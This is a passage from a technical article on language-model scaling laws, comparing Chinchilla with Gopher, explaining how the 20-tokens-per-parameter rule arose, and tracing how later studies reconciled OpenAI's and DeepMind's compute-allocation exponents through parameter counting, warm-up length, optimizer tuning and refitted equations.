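| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, according to the abstract. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that level 15 months early. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks.

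The advantage ranges from zero on PIQA and less than 2 points on HellaSwag to 7 points or more on exam questions, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Some of the large gains are in tests of factual knowledge, where training on more text gives a model an advantage. The benchmark results therefore measure the effect of the new allocation less directly than the loss does.

### What else changed between Gopher and Chinchilla

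Chinchilla was not simply a smaller Gopher trained for longer. DeepMind made several other changes:

- **Optimizer.** DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam and Chinchilla with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as a separate step. In tests with models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower final loss. It overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the schedule.
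- **Numerical precision.** Both models did most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. For Chinchilla, the optimizer also kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, so that rounding would not swallow very small updates.
- **Tokenizer.** Chinchilla's tokenizer skips a step that replaces some special characters with simpler ones, which the researchers found helpful for mathematics and chemistry. About 94% of its vocabulary is the same as Gopher's.
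- **Data mix.** The share of books rose from 27% to 30% and the share of code from 3% to 4%. MassiveWeb fell from 48% to 45%, and Wikipedia from 2% to 1%.

When the researchers trained a 680-million-parameter model with both the old and the new optimizer and precision settings, the new settings produced the better model. They did not train a Gopher-sized model with Chinchilla's settings, or a Chinchilla-sized model with Gopher's, so they could not say how much of Chinchilla's advantage came from these changes.

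The loss on other text gives a rough indication. Hoffmann and colleagues reported both models' loss, in bits per byte, on 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The tokenizer hardly changed between the models, so percentage changes in bits per byte are nearly the same as percentage changes in nats per token. Chinchilla's loss was lower on every part, by between 2.7% and 16.5%, with a median of 4.2%. The fitted equation predicts a fall of 2.8% from the change in size and data alone, or 2.4% with the more precise constants.

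If the equation were exact and applied equally well to the Pile, a third or more of the typical improvement would have come from something else. One candidate is the optimizer. Another is overlap between the training text and the test text, which the researchers warned could inflate the results of a model trained on four times as much text. A third is the training mix, since Chinchilla's contained more books and the largest gain, 16.5%, was on a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. These effects can't be separated with only two large models, each trained once.

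These doubts affect the size of Chinchilla's advantage more than the direction of the result. The IsoFLOP runs and the test at 10^21 FLOPs favoured smaller models without any change of optimizer or tokenizer. By OpenAI's 2020 rule, Gopher was already too small for its compute budget, so cutting its size by a factor of four should have been a serious mistake. It is hard to believe that minor changes to the training setup could have made up for that.

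But the comparison provides little evidence about the exact exponent. Any rule under which 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion would have passed the test, and the equation predicts almost the same loss for a model half Chinchilla's size. The researchers acknowledged that they had not run tests at budgets between those of their small runs and Chinchilla's.

### Where the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from

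The rule that a model should train on 20 tokens per parameter comes from the envelope method's projections and from Chinchilla itself, whose 1.4 trillion training tokens are 20 times its 70 billion parameters. The envelope method's ratio is almost constant across model sizes because its exponent is very close to 0.5. The other methods gave ratios that rise with model size, as the table shows. The ratios are calculated from the paper's projected token counts.

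| Model size | Envelope | IsoFLOP | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

Under the rule, D is 20N, so C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², and the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget, this gives 69 billion parameters. For GPT-3's budget, it gives about a trillion tokens and 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's actual size.

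Under this rule, larger models soon need very large datasets. According to the envelope projections, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, more than all of MassiveText. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times Gopher's compute. The researchers concluded that developers should put more effort into collecting good data, though they could only speculate that the quality of the extra text would matter.

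The large models that DeepMind compared with Chinchilla were far below this ratio, with the possible exception of Google's LaMDA. Hoffmann and colleagues first listed LaMDA's training data as 168 billion tokens, then changed the figure to 768 billion in the paper's NeurIPS version later in 2022, which won an Outstanding Paper award. If the later figure is correct, LaMDA had 5.6 tokens per parameter instead of 1.2, and its developers had not kept to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

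Google's PaLM, released shortly after Chinchilla, outperformed it on a range of tasks even though its training didn't follow the rule. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 768 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, but it used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla. The published equation gives PaLM a loss of 1.925, slightly below Chinchilla's 1.937, so its better performance was consistent with DeepMind's laws. In April 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute budget would have been a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

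*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but does not account for the resources needed to use the model afterwards. Chinchilla needs about a quarter of Gopher's memory and compute for each token it produces. A developer who expects heavy use can reduce both further by training an even smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

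## 2022 to 2024: why the two studies disagreed

In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's high allocation exponent mainly to its learning-rate schedule, and most readers accepted this for two years. In June 2024, two groups independently tested the explanation. Both found that learning-rate decay hardly affects the exponent, but that OpenAI's way of counting parameters and compute does affect it. One group also found that OpenAI had used too long a learning-rate warmup and unsuitable optimizer settings for its small models.

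### The learning-rate explanation

OpenAI's main runs all followed one schedule, in which the learning rate fell to zero over 131 billion tokens, so losses read early in a run were higher than a matched schedule would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues argued in a few sentences that such losses had misled OpenAI. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. At a small compute budget, the best choice is a small model trained on few tokens.
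2. Losses from the early part of a long schedule make short training look worse than it is.
3. The comparison at a small budget therefore favours even smaller models, which can train on more tokens for the same compute.
4. At a large budget, the best runs come closer to the full length of the schedule, so the bias is smaller.
5. The best number of tokens then seems to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size seems to grow fast.

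In DeepMind's supporting experiment, the loss rose when the learning-rate schedule was much longer than the training run. The experiment did not show that the schedule changes the exponent, because the researchers never estimated the exponent under both kinds of schedule.

Their second reason was that OpenAI's models were small, and small models give different projections from large ones because of the slight curve in the best model size.

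The learning-rate schedule was the part of the Chinchilla paper's explanation that other people repeated. Soon after the paper came out, a forum user wrote that OpenAI had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made some networks look worse than they could have been and distorted the laws. Readers weren't always sure of the direction of the distortion. In one discussion, a commenter wrote that OpenAI's fixed amount of text had been too small for the smaller models, and another asked whether it was the other way round. According to Porian and colleagues, two later papers on training methods also attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay.

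### Rebuilding the 2020 result

Porian and colleagues, led from Tel Aviv University, set out to reproduce OpenAI's exponent and then remove its possible causes one at a time. They trained 16 sizes of transformer, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. Their parameter count included the output layer but not the table that turns tokens into vectors.

"Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models" (2024) used two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit and resembles OpenAI's training text, while RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from Common Crawl and resembles DeepMind's largest source. The models had a more modern design than OpenAI's, but the batch size and the learning-rate warm-up and decay matched those in OpenAI's 2020 study.

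The analysis was close to DeepMind's IsoFLOP method. The researchers chose 12 compute budgets, each twice the one before, from 1.25×10^16 to 2.56×10^19 FLOPs. At each budget they found the best model size by interpolating between the models' losses, and then fitted a line to the best sizes. A full experiment took less than 2 PF-days when a single run per model could supply the losses for every budget.

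| Experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

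The starting exponents are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they corrected for batch size. The last row agrees with DeepMind's result. It keeps the corrected compute count and the shorter warm-up but holds the learning rate constant after the warm-up instead of decaying it. The last column shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by a factor of almost 200 across the budgets in OpenAI's set-up, but hardly varied after all the corrections.

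### Compute that OpenAI left out

Kaplan and colleagues excluded the output layer, the matrix that scores every possible next token, when they calculated model size and compute. The smallest model in the 2024 study has 5.17 million parameters, but 4.84 million of them are in the output layer, so it has only 0.33 million by Kaplan's count. Excluding the output layer removes only 8% of the largest model's parameters.

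If a researcher gives the smallest model a budget of 1.25×10^16 FLOPs, OpenAI's count, which omits the output layer, allows 6.3 billion training tokens. Including the output layer reduces that to 0.4 billion. A researcher who omits the layer therefore compares a small model trained on almost 16 times as many tokens as the budget allows with a large model trained on about the right number.

Small models therefore look more efficient than they are. This makes the estimate of the best model size too low at small compute budgets and nearly right at large ones, so the line fitted through the estimates is too steep. Counting the output layer reduced the exponent by 0.13 on RefinedWeb and by 0.17 on OpenWebText2.

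### A warm-up too long for small models

OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. That was 1.2% of a full run, which was reasonable for models that trained until they stopped improving. But the allocation rule depends on much shorter runs, some of which ended before the warm-up did.

A model with 10 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter uses 200 million tokens. With OpenAI's warm-up, the learning rate is still climbing from near zero when this run ends and has reached only 13% of its peak, so the model has learned very little from each token. A model half as large could train on 400 million tokens with the same compute, and its learning rate would reach about 25% of the peak.

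The warm-up makes small models need longer training, for reasons unrelated to the best use of compute. Porian and colleagues described the models as forced to use extra tokens to "escape" the warm-up. After that, the best number of tokens grows only slowly, since the models already have more than they need, and nearly all of the additional compute goes into model size.

To illustrate the effect on the slope, suppose the true best model sizes are 10 million parameters at 1.2×10^16 FLOPs and 500 million at 3×10^19, both at 20 tokens per parameter. Model size grows 50-fold while compute grows 2,500-fold, so the exponent is 0.50. At the larger budget, the warm-up takes up only 16% of the run and has little effect. If the warm-up halves the apparent best size at the smaller budget, to 5 million, model size seems to grow 100-fold and the exponent becomes 0.59.

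The measured effect was about as large. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, so a 10-million-parameter model would warm up for 10 million tokens. This lowered the exponent by a further 0.10 on both datasets. The best run at every budget was now at least five times as long as its warm-up.

They checked the rule by training a model with 108 million parameters, more than ten times as large as the one in the example above, on about 2.1 billion tokens with seven different warm-ups. The loss was 3.532 nats with their rule and stayed within about 0.015 of that for warm-ups from a quarter of that length to eight times that length. It rose to 3.586 with a warm-up 16 times as long, which at 1.7 billion tokens was close to the length of OpenAI's.

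The problem is visible in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 plot of the best number of training steps against compute. Porian and colleagues pointed out that at many budgets the points are below 3,000 steps or not far above. The line that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their batch-adjusted values rises only from about 3,600 steps at a millionth of a PF-day to 5,400 at one PF-day.

OpenAI's researchers interpreted the flatness of this line as a property of language models, and said the true exponent for steps might be zero. But a fixed 3,000-step warm-up would also tend to produce a nearly flat line just above 3,000 steps. The paper gives the warm-up length in its description of the training procedure, so readers could have made this comparison as soon as the paper was published.

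### Matching the decay to the run

After correcting these two errors, Porian and colleagues tested DeepMind's explanation directly. For each compute budget, they trained seven model sizes from scratch, using a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak exactly when the budget ran out. This roughly doubled the compute for the experiment, because they could no longer use one run to measure the loss at several budgets.

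Matching the schedule lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57 and made the points fit a straight line slightly better. This closed only about a third of the remaining gap to 0.50, and less than a tenth of the original gap. The 95% confidence intervals before and after the change overlap substantially on OpenWebText2 and just meet on RefinedWeb.

One reason is that the fourth step of DeepMind's argument hardly applied. At the budgets in this study, the best run was never longer than 10 billion tokens. By then, the learning rate in OpenAI's schedule had fallen by less than 1.5%. The runs that determined the exponent therefore all had a practically constant learning rate after the warm-up, and none came near the end of the schedule, where the bias would have disappeared.

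Decay still lowered the loss considerably, and by more at larger budgets. But the best model size depends on how models with the same budget compare. If decay lowers the loss of a 50-million-parameter model and a 100-million-parameter model by about the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. This seems to be roughly what happened.

### Batch size, learning rate and β2

The last correction concerns training settings that suited large models better than small ones. With OpenAI's batch of 524,288 tokens, a 5-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens takes only 191 steps. Kaplan and colleagues knew their batch was too large for small models and adjusted for it afterwards with a formula. Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings in 642 short runs and used the results to set the batch size and learning rate for each model size.

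| | Before tuning, all models | 5 million parameters, tuned | 901 million parameters, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, tokens | 524,288 | 40,960 | 1,310,720 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.0024 |
| β2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With the smaller batch, the 5-million-parameter model gets about 2,400 steps from the same 100 million tokens.

The AdamW optimizer scales each parameter's step using a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, and β2 determines how far back the average reaches. At 0.95 it covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.99 roughly the last 100. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so a short average is unreliable. When the researchers kept β2 at 0.95, small batches performed poorly and the trend in the best batch size no longer held for small models.

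Porian and colleagues' results also conflict with the theory behind OpenAI's batch correction. According to that theory, training uses tokens almost equally efficiently at any batch size well below the critical size. But they found that each model had a best batch size, below which the loss rose. They suggested that more tuning might remove this effect.

Tuning brought the exponent to 0.497 on RefinedWeb, even without learning rate decay. When extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the fitted line gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The exponent was 0.518 on OpenWebText2, where the researchers reused the settings without retuning them.

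Porian and colleagues chose the settings by training every model on 20 tokens per parameter, DeepMind's ratio. This could have favored models trained at that ratio and biased the result toward it, a concern they raised themselves. To check, they used losses recorded partway through the search to estimate how much each model could have gained from settings chosen for other ratios. Accounting for those gains moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from OpenAI's value. The estimate covers only models of up to about 220 million parameters, but larger models were less sensitive to these settings.

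They also trained the largest model on about 14 billion tokens with the recommended batch size and learning rate, and with 12 other combinations of the two. The recommended pair gave the lowest loss.

### How much each error contributed

Removing errors in a fixed order can exaggerate the effects of some and hide those of others, so a further experiment by Porian and colleagues is useful. They kept the tuned settings but restored the other two errors by ignoring the output layer and using the long warm-up. The exponent was 0.717, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI recommended after its batch correction.

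Without the matched decay, tuning lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by 0.12 when applied first and by 0.11 when applied last. The output layer accounted for 0.13 of the drop and the warm-up for 0.10, so the three errors contributed about equally to the gap between 0.84 and 0.50.

The same experiment suggests that OpenAI's batch correction worked reasonably well. It lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, and actually training with better batches had a similar effect. The gap between OpenAI's recommended exponent of 0.73 and DeepMind's 0.50 came mostly from the other two errors, which OpenAI had not corrected.

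It may also explain why the October 2020 follow-up on images, video and mathematics found exponents near 0.7. According to Porian and colleagues, that study also undercounted compute and used a long warm-up, but its researchers had tuned the settings of their smaller models. The same combination gave an exponent of 0.717 for text.

OpenAI's errors were hard to notice because they nearly cancelled out on a plot of the lowest loss against compute. The long warm-up and large batches each raised the losses of small models by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, which moved those points up. Leaving the output layer out of the compute count understated the compute these models used, which moved the points left. As a result, the curve from OpenAI's set-up almost coincided with the fully corrected one. OpenAI could therefore forecast the loss well even though its rule for dividing compute between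 model size and training data was poor.

### Deriving the 2020 exponent from the 2022 formula

Pearce and Song, at Microsoft Research and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumed that DeepMind's formula was correct and calculated what OpenAI would have found by applying its own way of counting to small models. They used only information from published papers.

They first needed the relation between N, the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, and the total, N_T. If a transformer's depth grows in proportion to the length of its vectors, N grows as the cube of that length. The tables grow only in direct proportion to it, so they grow as N^(1/3). Fitting this relation to the sizes of DeepMind's models gave

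N_T = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

The tables are larger than the rest of the model until N reaches about 10 million.

Next, they substituted this total into DeepMind's equation for the loss. OpenAI's compute, C′, also leaves out the tables, so D is C′/(6N) and the loss becomes

L = E + A/(N + 47,491·N^(1/3))^α + B/(C′/6N)^β.

The last step is to find the N that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C′. The balancing argument that Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2019 works here with one change. When N rises by 1%, the total number of parameters rises by less than 1%, because the tables grow more slowly than the rest. The size term therefore falls by less than α%, while the matching 1% cut in tokens still raises the data term by β%. This makes a larger model look less worthwhile, so the calculation favours more tokens.

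The table gives the number of tokens that would make each of two models the best choice for its budget. The numbers come from DeepMind's equation, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they refitted it (A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366).

| | Small model | Larger model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the tables | 1 million | 100 million | 100 times |
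| All parameters | 5.7 million | 122 million | 21 times |
| Rise in all parameters when N rises by 1% | 0.45% | 0.88% | |
| **Counting everything** | | | |
| Best number of tokens | 0.17 billion | 3.1 billion | 18 times |
| Compute, FLOPs | 5.8×10^15 | 2.3×10^18 | 390 times |
| **Leaving out the tables** | | | |
| Best number of tokens | 1.5 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.9 times |
| Compute, FLOPs | 9.0×10^15 | 2.6×10^18 | 290 times |

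If a researcher counts all parameters, the model grows 21-fold while compute grows 390-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.51. Leaving out the embedding tables changes the growth to 100-fold for the model and 290-fold for compute, which raises the exponent to 0.81 even though the formula for the loss is the same. Without the tables, the small model seems to need nine times as many tokens as it should, and the larger one only 1.4 times as many.

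The relation between N and C′ is not a power law, so the exponent varies with model size. Pearce and Song's slope formula gives an exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models. It rises to almost 1 at around 2 million non-embedding parameters, then falls to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion. For very large models it approaches 0.51, the value one gets by including the embeddings.

To imitate OpenAI's study, Pearce and Song simulated learning curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting the embedding tables. They fitted a single straight line to the best model sizes and got a slope of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. Both are close to OpenAI's 0.73.

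They then ran a small experiment with five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters, each trained on 262 million or 524 million tokens of text from books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the tables.

The same five sizes gave them a test of the learning-rate explanation. They counted all the parameters and compared four ways of setting the rate:

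- With the same constant rate for every model, the exponent was 0.58.
- With the best constant rate for each model, it was 0.49.
- With the best rate for each model and one cosine decay per model, which they took to be OpenAI's method, it was 0.46.
- With the best rate and six separate runs per model, each with its own cosine decay, as in DeepMind's study, it was again 0.49.

If DeepMind's explanation is right, matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, instead of using a single decay for all of them, should lower the exponent. Here the exponent rose slightly. Results from five very small models can't show whether a difference of 0.03 is real, but they don't support a large effect in the direction DeepMind proposed.

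### Where the two accounts differ

Porian and colleagues set out to explain OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected 0.73. This partly explains why they listed different causes, since an unsuitable batch size is needed to explain 0.88 but is much less necessary to explain 0.73.

Pearce and Song's explanation does not account for the warm-up. If the parameter count alone raises the exponent from about 0.5 to at least 0.74, as they calculated, the long warm-up should have pushed OpenAI's corrected exponent well above 0.73. Porian and colleagues noted that Pearce and Song had not identified the warm-up problem. Pearce and Song called the two sets of findings complementary and listed the warm-up among the differences that probably had a minor effect.

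The evidence that the warm-up mattered is stronger than the evidence that it was minor. Porian and colleagues changed it while holding everything else fixed, and the exponent fell by 0.10 on two datasets. Pearce and Song did not vary it. Their estimate of how much the parameter count explains also depends on using DeepMind's formula far outside the range of its data. Their smallest simulated model has about 440,000 parameters in total, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest models in DeepMind's analysis. If the formula is somewhat wrong for such small models, the parameter count could explain less of the gap than they estimated, and the warm-up could explain more.

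Pearce and Song also tried to reconcile the two laws for how the lowest loss falls with compute. Their simulated curves gave an exponent of −0.066 or −0.069, which roughly matches the −0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported before applying their batch correction. The match is worse with the corrected value, −0.050, which belongs with the 0.73 used in the rest of Pearce and Song's analysis.

Neither account attributes much of the disagreement to the training text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had suggested that better text favours larger models, after it measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models on some of the text more than once.

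### What is left of DeepMind's explanation

DeepMind was right that a schedule much longer than the run raises the loss, and matching their lengths, as it advised, still gives a better model. But it was mostly wrong to infer that the higher loss meant a higher exponent, at least at the scale of OpenAI's experiments. In the 2024 tests, matching the decay to the run length either lowered or raised the exponent by 0.03.

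Hoffmann and colleagues can be read more generously. They wrote that OpenAI had used a fixed "learning rate schedule for all models", and a schedule includes the warm-up, so on this reading they named the right part of the training procedure. Porian and colleagues considered this reading and rejected it, because DeepMind's supporting experiment varied only the decay and later researchers had also taken the claim to be about decay. DeepMind's explanation, that short training looks worse than it is, does resemble the effect of the warm-up, but DeepMind looked for the cause in the decay at the end of the schedule when it was actually the warm-up at the start.

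DeepMind's second reason has held up better. Each of the errors shrinks as models grow, because the output layer becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings. Most of DeepMind's models had more than 500 million parameters. In the 2024 study, the output layer made up only 11% of a 612-million-parameter model. OpenAI's small models needed corrections that larger ones mostly did not need, so a straight line fitted to both would have the wrong slope.

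The learning rate schedule could still affect the exponent at larger budgets if decay helps some model sizes more than others there. Porian and colleagues measured the exponent only at budgets less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget, and the benefit of decay was still growing with compute. An effect at larger budgets would not explain OpenAI's result, however, because OpenAI's runs were small.

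## 2024 to 2026: how well the corrected ratio has held up

DeepMind's third method, a single equation fitted to all its runs, implied about 60 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget, while the other two gave 22. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a faulty fit. Later studies tested the parameter counts, the IsoFLOP method and the equation. They support the conclusion that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate, but leave the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter much less certain.

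### Repairing the third fit

DeepMind had not released the losses of its individual runs, but one plot in its paper shows the runs as dots, placed by model size and compute and coloured by loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the plot to a format that stores each dot's position and colour as text, then matched the colours to the plot's scale. This gave them data for 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

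They set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the losses were unusually high. Fitting DeepMind's equation to the other 240 gave

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The published equation fitted these runs badly, mostly because of its rounded constants. Rounding the data exponent alone raises the data term by 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. But the ratio of 60 comes from the unrounded constants, so rounding does not explain it.

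The high ratio arose because the program that searched for the best constants stopped early. DeepMind had averaged the fitting error over its runs instead of adding it up. The average is lowest at the same constants as the sum, but it is hundreds of times smaller. A search program usually stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold, and it reaches that threshold much sooner when the error is scaled down. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed that the search had stopped early.

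This equation is especially prone to the problem. In a simulated example, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the fitting error responded strongly to changes in the exponents α and β but hardly at all to changes in A and B, so a program can settle on values for the exponents and stop while A and B are still wrong.

The early stop also explains DeepMind's implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. To estimate the uncertainty, DeepMind had refitted the equation to random samples of the runs, but each search stopped close to where it started, so the estimates were nearly identical. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 runs, and their own 80% interval was roughly 50 times as wide.

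The refitted allocation exponent is 0.513 (standard error 0.018), consistent with the 0.50 and 0.49 from DeepMind's other methods. For Gopher's compute budget, the new constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's parameter and token counts. The three methods now agree, but they all rely on the same training runs, so an error in those runs could affect all three.

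### Whether model size and text should grow equally

One possible error was in the parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of the 50 models in DeepMind's paper from their listed dimensions. The standard formula gave a different count from the printed one for every model, with an average difference of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matched the printed count for 44 of the 50.

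The researchers refitted the equation with the printed counts and with each formula's counts. The constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor didn't change the growth rates, but adding or subtracting a fixed number did. The smallest model had 42 million parameters. Subtracting about 40 million from every model's count lowered α to 0.20, and adding 40 million raised it to 0.48. If β is about 0.37, the allocation exponent is 0.65 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. OpenAI made roughly this kind of error when it left the embedding tables out of its counts.

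Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's results withstand sizeable errors. That is fair for the discrepancies they found in the paper, but in their own test, a fixed error of tens of millions of parameters changed the exponent considerably.

The IsoFLOP method has a different weakness. Czech and colleagues studied what happens when researchers fit a parabola to the losses at a fixed budget, as DeepMind did. Let w be the logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size. The part of the loss that depends on the split is then

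S·e^(−αw) + T·e^(βw),

where S and T are the size and data terms at the optimum, and αS = βT. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric and the parabola has its lowest point in the right place. Otherwise, one side is steeper and the lowest point of the parabola shifts. The shift depends on the exponents and on the range of model sizes tested, but not on the budget. Every estimate is therefore wrong by the same factor, and the slope of the line through them is still correct.

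Researchers have to guess the best model size before an experiment so they can centre their tests on it, and a wrong guess can distort the exponent. The exponent is unaffected if the guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, but it changes if the error grows with the budget. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this growing error in published curves from DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They did not estimate how much it had changed DeepMind's exponent of 0.49.

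They also fitted the equation directly to 217 of the recovered DeepMind runs, all with budgets below 10^21 FLOPs. The exponent was 0.56 or 0.57, depending on how they scored the errors. Their constants are close to those that Besiroglu and colleagues got when they kept the five unusual runs, so a handful of runs may account for much of the difference from 0.513. (The table for that alternative fit gives an allocation exponent of 0.512, but the α and β printed beside it imply 0.567.)

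More independent evidence comes from new training runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, used 134 runs of their own and 404 from an earlier study called Farseer. In DeepMind's equation, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In the Farseer runs, extra text helped larger models more. OpenAI's 2020 formula for L(N, D) allowed for such an interaction, so the Meta researchers combined the two:

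L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives DeepMind's equation. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the main datasets, but between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of code runs and on DeepMind's original data, where the new formula brought little improvement.

The outer exponent k does not change the rule for dividing compute, because at a fixed budget the loss is lowest where the sum inside the brackets is lowest. The allocation exponent is still β/(α+β), but α and β take different values when k is free to vary. On the Farseer runs, the best token-to-parameter ratio fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.11, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of about 0.56. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, α and β give an exponent of 0.46, so the ratio rose. They concluded that whether the ratio rises or falls with compute depends on the data and the model design.

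These later estimates range from 0.46 to 0.57, well below OpenAI's 0.73. Growing model size and training data at exactly the same rate is therefore a convenient approximation, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters may drift slowly up or down with scale.

### How many tokens per parameter

The ratio is harder to estimate than the exponent, because some errors can shift every estimate of the best size without changing the exponent. Czech and colleagues calculated that, for a surface with DeepMind's published exponents, fitting parabolas underestimates the best number of tokens by 0.3% if the tests run from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% if they run from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The error reaches 23% for a surface on which one exponent is three times the other.

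Parabola fits can be less accurate in real experiments. Using the IsoFLOP runs behind Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that fitting parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the equation directly. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Removing badly centred points and budgets with too little curvature made the two methods nearly agree. These figures assume the direct fit is correct, so they reflect disagreement between the methods as much as a known loss.

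The table compares three fits of DeepMind's equation, all to DeepMind's runs. The last three columns are calculated from each fit's constants, using the unrounded values for DeepMind's own fit.

| Fit | Allocation exponent | Best size at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter | Predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, more than 400 runs | 0.46 | 40 billion | 60 | 0.046 nats |
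| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 | 0.026 nats |
| Czech and colleagues, 217 runs | 0.57 | 124 billion | 6 | 0.008 nats |

All three fits put Gopher's 280 billion parameters well above the best size, but their recommended ratios vary tenfold. The middle row is the most credible because it agrees with DeepMind's other methods and corrects the known fault. The 217-run fit also predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.4% lower than Gopher's, whereas DeepMind measured a typical improvement of 4.2% on other text. If that fit is right, differences in training settings would have to explain nearly all of the measured improvement.

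This uncertainty matters little at Chinchilla's scale. Even if the 217-run fit were right and the best ratio were 6, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would have wasted only about an eighth of its compute. The uncertainty grows at larger budgets, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs or more.

### Forecasting the loss of larger models

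Developers also use these equations to predict the loss of a planned model, and the choice of equation and fitting method can greatly affect the accuracy of the prediction. Videau and colleagues tested their formula on runs they had left out of the fit. It reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for three large runs of their own, at about 10^22 FLOPs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% for the largest Farseer runs.

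The two formulas also give different estimates of the irreducible loss, the lowest value the loss could eventually reach. On the Meta team's runs, the estimate was 1.75 with DeepMind's equation and 1.14 with the new one. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not show which estimate was right.

Even researchers who agree on the equation can get very different forecasts from the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted DeepMind's equation to four published sets of runs, including those recovered from DeepMind's plot. They used a search much like DeepMind's, starting from 3,125 combinations of constants. Then they looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and extended each fit to 300 times the largest measured budget.

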